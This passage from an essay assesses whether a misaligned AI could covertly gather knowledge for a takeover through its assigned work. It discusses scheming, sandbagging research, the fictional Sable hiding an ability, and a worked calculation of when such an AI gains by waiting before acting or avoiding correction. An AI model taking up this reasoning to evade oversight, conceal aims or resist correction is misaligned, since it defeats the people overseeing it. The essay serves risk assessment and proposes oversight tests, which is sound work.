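People who study these incidents disagree about how alarming they are. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that if "you ask an AI system to hack", it hacks, and that talk of AI going rogue distracts from the people who set up the test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI, replied in effect that agents from several developers keep choosing routes nobody authorised, despite the developers' enormous financial reasons to prevent it. AISI seems closer to Hobbhahn, and later investigated how alignment failures, as well as poor security, had contributed to its own incident (AISI, 2026).

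Neither view assumes that the AI has a hidden aim. Hobbhahn's suggests that instructions alone would not stop an AI with such an aim from learning covertly. Mitchell's implies that overseers looking for unassigned experiments will mostly find agents trying too hard. In AISI's test, about 8% of the runs contained an unauthorised action. A screen that treated every such action as a sign of a secret plan would produce far more false alarms than the screen in the earlier example.

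### What would count as evidence of a hidden aim

Researchers at AISI warned against reading too much into such behaviour a year before the incidents. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were delighted when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but nobody had worked out how often she would produce an apt pair of signs by chance. The excitement ended when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that his trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

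Summerfield and colleagues found similar problems in work on AI. In an often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to exclude machines. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. In a study of cheating at chess, researchers used too broad a definition, counting an unexpected move as a possible attempt to confuse the opponent when it could just as easily have been a bad move. The finding about cheating was still sound for one model, o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games.

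An AI that chooses an odd experiment may be following a plan, or it may simply have chosen badly. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability, whether an AI can do something, from propensity, whether it tends to. AISI's sandbox tests measure capability, and finding that an AI can steer its work without detection does not show whether it does so.

Their recommendations apply fairly directly to the tile factory. An investigator should write down beforehand which trials an AI interested in flowerpots would choose, then count every choice it makes, including the unremarkable ones. They should also set up a comparison in which the AI can learn nothing about flowerpots from the moisture trials. If the AI still prefers those trials, its preference probably has nothing to do with flowerpots.

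Some of this criticism does not apply to the 2026 incidents. They involved real people and systems rather than invented stories, and AISI reported how many runs went wrong as well as describing the worst one. The incidents make it much harder to dismiss unauthorised behaviour as role-play, but evidence about motive is still missing. Summerfield and colleagues also never claimed that scheming was impossible.

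As of early December 2026, there is no public case of an AI using its assigned work to gather knowledge for a hidden aim of its own.

How reassuring that is depends on whether people would have recognised and published such a case. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies publish far too little evidence for outsiders to judge. Even if none of AISI's 122 runs contained a hidden aim, and AISI would have recognised one, the rule of three still allows a rate of about 2.5% in runs like those, or about 250 in 10,000 sessions.

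The lack of a case is also stronger evidence against some kinds of learning than others. Unassigned experiments leave traces, and people found traces of several less dangerous things in 2026, so they would probably have noticed unassigned experiments that were frequent and careless. An AI could have steered its assigned work without anyone recognising it. Incidental learning could never have produced a case, because an AI that learns this way has done nothing wrong.

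## What follows for the claim that takeover needs no experiments

With no known case to study, an assessor has to judge covert learning by the argument for it. That argument concerns a misaligned AI that wants to take over, and it has five premises:

1. The AI needs some empirical knowledge that it cannot work out from existing data.
2. The work that people assign to it can supply that knowledge.
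3. The AI, its copies or its successors retain what the work teaches.
4. People do not notice in time that the AI is using the work for its own ends.
5. The AI can afford to wait while it learns.

If all five are true, the AI can learn what its plan requires from experiments that other people run and pay for. It would still need the means to carry out the plan.

### What the argument gains and gives up

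The five premises are compatible with Sokolsky and dankrad's point about trial and error, because the AI does its trial and error through its assigned work. Someone who worries about takeover therefore doesn't have to argue that takeover needs no experiments, only that the experiments don't look dangerous.

If an AI has to learn what it needs for a takeover through its assigned work, it can't act as soon as it exists. The AI in *AGI Ruin* needs little more than internet access and a few suppliers. An AI that learns on the job has to get the right jobs, do them well and stay in use until it has learned enough. People influence all of this. Employers choose the jobs, developers decide what a model remembers and when to retire it, and overseers decide what to check.

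The first premise differs from the others because, if it is false, the AI already knows enough and safeguards on its work make no difference. Suppose, for illustration, that the first premise has a 90% chance of being true and each of the others has an independent 50% chance. The AI then has a 10% chance of needing nothing new and about a 6% chance of learning what it needs at work, or 16% in all. If better monitoring halved the chance that the fourth premise is true, the 6% would fall by about 3 percentage points and the 10% would not change. The critics' argument that takeover requires experiments is therefore good news mainly because, if they are right, safeguards on the AI's work can reduce the risk.

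The premises are probably not independent. A more capable AI would get jobs with more responsibility and also be harder to oversee. If the last four premises were either all true or all false, the total would be 55% instead of 16%.

### Sokolsky's estimate of 30 years

Sokolsky described something close to this argument in 2022, while trying to show that Yudkowsky's scenario was much too fast. *Contra EY* begins with projects that people finished quickly. Lockheed designed and built a fighter aircraft in 143 days during the Second World War, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after the virus was sequenced. Sokolsky objects that these projects drew on decades of earlier work, and lists how long people took to develop technologies that had much less earlier work to build on.

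| Technology | Period that Sokolsky counts | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | From the Wright brothers' first work to mass manufacture | 27 |
| Submarine | From the *Nautilus* of 1800 to one that could sink a warship | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | From Einstein's paper on relativity to Hiroshima | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | From the first synthesis to mass manufacture | 36 |
| LED lighting | From experiment to commercial use | At least 30 |
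| Digital photography | Until it overtook film on cost and quality | About 30 |

An AI would think faster than these inventors, but Sokolsky argues that it would still need people to do the physical work of its research and to keep it running. Making even a pencil takes loggers, miners, railways and power stations, so an AI would have to replace a vast workforce with machines before it could survive without people. Sokolsky predicts that this would take at least 30 years, however intelligent the AI was.

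An AI that didn't care about its own survival could skip that step. Sokolsky thinks its remaining options are either things people could already do without AI or new technologies that would again take decades. One commenter replied that few people can do such things and hardly any of them want to, so an AI that wanted to would add a good deal of danger.

In Sokolsky's own forecast, AGI appears around 2040. A few years of peace follow, during which people mock the researchers who warned about it. The AI then spends decades persuading people to let it run their supply chains and carry out complex experiments, supposedly to raise living standards. When it no longer needs people, it kills them, which by these dates would be in the 2070s. Sokolsky thus disputes Yudkowsky's timetable but expects his prediction to come true eventually, through experiments that people have agreed to.

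The 30-year figure is much weaker than the point about trial and error. Most of the periods in the table end with mass production or wide use, so they include the time a technology took to spread as well as the time people took to learn to make it. A commenter pointed out that about 200,000 aeroplanes served in the First World War, only about 15 years after the first one flew. Another noted that for much of the 63 years listed for submarines, nobody was pressing very hard for better ones. The 40 years for the atomic bomb start with a theory that had nothing to do with weapons, and the American project that built the bomb took less than four years.

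Moderna's vaccine appears among both the fast projects and the slow ones. People took 36 years to develop the technology and then 45 days to use it against a new virus. An AI that waited for people to develop such a technology might need only something like 45 days to use it.

Sokolsky also expected persuasion to take a long time. Within four years of the essay, Ginkgo was letting GPT-5 design tens of thousands of reactions, because both Ginkgo and OpenAI wanted the results. Sokolsky therefore overestimated how long people would take to let an AI run complex experiments. The estimate may still hold for control of whole supply chains, which is far more to hand over.

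### How long 200 rounds of testing would take

One of Sokolsky's readers suggested a better way to estimate the time, by asking how long each feedback cycle lasts and how much the AI learns from it. If a plan needs 200 successive rounds of tests, each depending on the result of the last, the total time depends on how long each round takes.

| Turnaround time | Example | Time for 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
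| 1 hour | A software test | About 8 days |
| 1 week | A batch of chips from a hypothetical, much faster factory | About 4 years |
| 3 weeks | A later round of experiments at Ginkgo | About 11 and a half years |
| 10 weeks | A batch of chips from a somewhat faster factory | About 38 years |
| 18 weeks | A batch of chips today | About 69 years |

The idea of faster factories comes from a comment that *Contra EY* quotes. The commenter could easily imagine a superintelligence shortening the 14 to 24 weeks it takes to make a batch of chips, but wasn't sure whether it could get that down to ten weeks or one. Either way, somebody would first have to design and install new machines, which would also take time.

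No single estimate can be right for every plan. The estimate of 30 years corresponds to a turnaround time of about eight weeks. It is more than a thousand times too long for a plan that needs only software tests, and less than half the time needed for a plan that requires 200 generations of chips.

Most plans would mix fast and slow tests, and the slow ones would take up nearly all the time. If 180 of the 200 rounds took an hour each and the other 20 took 18 weeks each, the series would last about seven years, and the fast rounds would take up about a week of that. An assessor can therefore ignore most of the software tests and focus on counting the slow rounds.

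Assigned work adds a further delay because the employer's project determines what the AI tests next. If the AI learned something useful for its plan from only one round in ten, 200 useful rounds would take 83 days at an hour per round and 115 years at Ginkgo's pace. The AI could shorten this by pooling results across many copies or by steering its work toward the tests it needs.

The figure of 200 rounds is an assumption. No one has published a count of the rounds a real takeover plan would need. The table also leaves out the time needed to build whatever the AI had learned to make.

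### Christiano's objections

Sokolsky's forecast and Yudkowsky's scenario both centre on one AI preparing in a world that other AIs have hardly changed. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks this is unrealistic. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering people, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he argues that by the time any AI could do so with molecular machines, other AIs would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have transformed human research.

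This is a strong objection to a story in which one AI invents a decisive weapon while everyone else works much as they did in 2022. It is less of a problem for a scenario in which an AI learns through its assigned work, since AIs already do a great deal of research in that scenario. The change Christiano expects would help a misaligned AI by putting more of what it needed in published papers and by giving it faster results from automated laboratories. But it would also give the people the AI hoped to overpower better technology, and better AIs to watch it with.

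Christiano also doubts that an AI could hide how capable it is. In Yudkowsky's scenarios, AIs often avoid impressive work so that nobody sees them as a threat. But developers train AIs by having them attempt difficult tasks and adjusting their weights towards whatever succeeds. An AI that deliberately failed would score worse than one that tried, so training would tend to remove this behavior. Christiano concludes that before any AI could develop molecular nanotechnology, people would certainly have seen another AI do something slightly less impressive.

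Researchers have tested part of this on models they trained to sandbag, meaning to conceal an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models, some of them sandbagging, and another team tried to tell which were which. The second team classified only one of the five correctly at first, and only two after being allowed to train the models. Yet training on a single correct demonstration of the task fully restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model. Training can evidently remove concealment that investigators fail to recognise, much as Christiano would expect.

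That success depended on a demonstration from the task on which the model was underperforming, and training on other tasks did not work. Developers would therefore have to know which ability to look for and have a correct answer to show the model, which is difficult if the ability exceeds their own. People had also trained these models to conceal their abilities, and such concealment may be easier to remove than a strategy a model arrived at by itself. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that models trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, but that training on examples quickly recovered the ability.

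An AI that learns through its assigned work has to hide only its aims, not its abilities. It gains by showing what it can do, since good work leads to harder jobs and wider access. The selection Christiano describes would favour such an AI. He agrees with Yudkowsky that, at some level of capability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training because doing so preserves their influence.

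In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines scheming as performing well in training in order to gain power later. He put the chance of this at about 25% if developers used ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to do it. This is one person's judgement about how an AI would behave in training. The estimate doesn't cover whether the AI could later learn anything useful from its assigned work.

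Training might still discourage steered work if the steering made the results worse. If a tile factory's AI accepted slightly more cracks in order to learn about flowerpots, its developer's training would favour a version that didn't. But when two sets of trials serve the factory equally well, choosing the one that also teaches the AI about flowerpots doesn't lower its score, so training doesn't discourage that choice.

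### Sable and the Riemann hypothesis

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable does hide an ability. Galvanic sets it problems that include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to a passage that AI in Context quotes, Sable could prove it but chooses not to, because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants".

An AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the open. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

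In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The letter's timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with a proof of a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis on 16 November, less than six weeks later.

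Less impressive results did come first, as Christiano predicted. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes a series of them over the previous six months. The series began with OpenAI's solution of a moderately famous geometry problem and included 706 significant results released at once in October. In August, Anthropic had published a partial result that Claude found after staff asked it to tackle the hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* explained at the time that the hypothesis remained open.

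These results gave people very little idea of when the proof would arrive. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters on Metaculus were predicting 2035 a week beforehand, according to Yudkowsky, and had predicted the 2040s as recently as July. An AI can evidently surprise people without hiding anything. A slightly weaker feat is a useful warning only if people can tell how soon the stronger one will follow.

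The proof is a poor test of the book, even though a real AI revealed exactly the ability that the fictional one concealed. Yudkowsky and Soares were describing an AI that already had a reason to avoid attention, and Claude may have no hidden aim. Even a misaligned AI might prefer to publish, if a famous result would make its developer trust it with more important work. Alpöge was also already pursuing a promising idea, so an AI that stopped helping could not have been sure of preventing the proof.

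Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI able to prove the hypothesis has a hidden aim. If an AI with such an aim would reveal the proof half the time, and an AI without one always would, seeing the proof lowers the estimate to about 5%. If the AI with a hidden aim would reveal it nine times out of ten, the estimate falls only to about 9%. The assessor would also learn little from seeing no proof, because an AI that couldn't prove the hypothesis would look the same as one that chose not to. Successful concealment also goes undetected, so most known cases would be AIs that revealed what they could do.

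The proof may be more informative about other kinds of danger. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and expects similar methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Williams thinks that may be right, but that this ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A takeover plan that depended on people or unfamiliar materials would also need other abilities.

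### Whether the AI can afford to wait

A misaligned AI that kept doing its assigned work would probably gain knowledge, and also access that no experiment could give it. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes the route to catastrophe he considers most likely. In it, AIs already design and run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most of the world's code and make most of its trades before anything goes wrong. An AI in that world would have learned how these systems work by running them, and would have much less left to seize.

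One commenter in the 2014 discussion thought an AI had no reason to hurry. *Can the AI afford to wait* gives two reasons it might hurry. Training or another part of development could change the AI's goal in a way that people might hardly notice but that would be a disaster for the AI. This particular AI might also never get another chance. The essay concludes that the danger of waiting could lead weaker AIs to attempt a takeover earlier than people would otherwise expect.

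Whether the AI should act now or wait depends on how quickly its chances improve and how likely it is to lose its opportunity while it waits. Suppose it would have a 2% chance of success today and a 20% chance after two more years of work. Let *h* be the chance in any month that its developer replaces or corrects it, or that a rival system acts first. Waiting is better if (1 − *h*)²⁴ × 0.20 is more than 0.02, which means *h* must be below about 9%. If the AI already had a 10% chance today, it should wait only if *h* were below about 3%. Weak AIs therefore have the most reason to wait, because they have little chance of success if they act now.

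Replacing or retraining models more often raises *h*, which makes patience less attractive to a misaligned AI. AIs would then tend to make more attempts and prepare them less well. Clumsy attempts are easier to defeat and would show people that the danger was real, though one could still do serious harm. A developer might also push an AI into acting by letting it learn that it was about to be corrected. One of Sokolsky's readers argued that such an AI would rather wreck the supply chain and probably fail than submit to correction and certainly fail. Another replied that the AI couldn't yet keep its own data centres running without people, so it might prefer to accept some changes to its goals if it expected to destroy itself.

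Replacement matters less to an AI if its successor shares its aims and it doesn't mind who achieves them. But a reader of *Making deals with early schemers* questioned whether an AI could ensure that its successor shared its aims. Its developer tried to give it the right aims and failed, so it isn't obvious why the AI would do better with its successor. And an AI that cared about its own survival would gain nothing from a successor's victory.

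The longer a plan takes, the more such handovers it has to survive. At Ginkgo's pace, 200 rounds would take more than 11 years, or 11 handovers if the developer released a new model every year. If the aim had a 90% chance of surviving each handover, it would have about a 31% chance of surviving all 11. With a 50% chance each time, that falls to about 0.05%. In contrast, 200 hourly software tests would finish in about eight days, long before any replacement. Patience is therefore much riskier for plans that rely on slow physical tests than for plans that rely on software, where overseers also find misuse harder to recognise.

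Rival systems could also shorten the time available. Another misaligned AI might act first or expose its competitor. Christiano adds that well-behaved AIs could use up the opportunities a misaligned AI would need to grow, for example by fixing software flaws that the misaligned AI had learned about.

An AI also has options besides attacking and waiting. *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that developers offer misaligned AIs something they want in return for cooperation. The proposal is meant for AIs that are unlikely to take over themselves or to create a successor that shares their aims and could take over. Such an AI gains little by waiting, so it might prefer even a modest offer, as long as it believed that people would keep their side of the deal.

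### Whether anything could refute the argument

Sceptics can object that this kind of argument fits whatever happens, because it treats bad behaviour as a sign that an AI is dangerous and good behaviour as a sign that it is waiting. Christiano similarly complains that some of Yudkowsky's predictions apply only from some later point, which leaves his record "impossible to assess". In the comments on *Contra EY*, one reader asked for an unambiguous sign that would change someone's mind about the speed of takeover while there was still time to act on it. Another agreed that this was the key issue but couldn't think of such a sign.

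The complaint is partly right. We can't tell a patient misaligned AI from a well-meaning one by its good work. It is also a mistake to treat good work as a sign of a plot, because a plot doesn't make good work any more likely. But good work is evidence against an impatient or careless misaligned AI, which would probably have given itself away by then.

The argument involves more than the claim that an AI might be pretending. People can test each of its premises, mostly with harmless tasks and without waiting for a takeover.

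| Premise | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The AI needs new empirical knowledge | AIs repeatedly design unfamiliar devices that work the first time, with no closely related test results to draw on |
| Assigned work can supply it | After months in a job, an AI does no better at a different task of its own than a fresh copy that never had the job |
| The AI or its successors retain it | Agents do equally well on later jobs after their developer erases their memories, and new models show no trace of what older ones learned |
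| People do not notice misuse in time | Overseers reliably catch AIs that testers have told to pursue a secret but harmless purpose at work, without stopping much honest work |
| The AI can afford to wait | Routine training reliably changes unwanted aims, or misaligned models in tests take early chances with poor odds |

The tile factory could run the test of oversight. Testers would tell some copies of the AI to learn about flowerpots while working on the cracking problem, and the overseers would not know which copies had this instruction or what it was. If the overseers caught all of 60 such copies, the rule of three would put their miss rate below about 5%. They would also have to publish their false alarms, because a team that accused every copy would catch all 60. The result would apply only to AIs about as capable as those tested, and only if the tested AIs had really tried to follow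 the instruction.

Someone who believed the argument could explain away a failure by saying the AI had underperformed on purpose. That suspicion is reasonable, and developers could test it by training the model on correct demonstrations of the same task, as in the sandbagging contest, and seeing whether it improved. If it didn't, and the believer could name no further test that would settle the matter, the sceptics' complaint would be fair.

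Evidence against the premises would not always be reassuring. If AIs began to build unfamiliar machines correctly at the first attempt, that would count against the first premise, but it would also mean that takeover had become easier. Evidence against any of the other four would make this route less likely for the kinds of plan and AI that people had tested. It could also go out of date, because a newer model with a better memory might retain information that the tested model lost.

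None of these tests would show whether a particular AI has a hidden aim. Christiano thinks people can also study that problem in advance, including the possibility that an AI behaves well to deceive them. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how much people can learn before the first attempt that matters, but both accept that an AI's developers have to get that attempt right.
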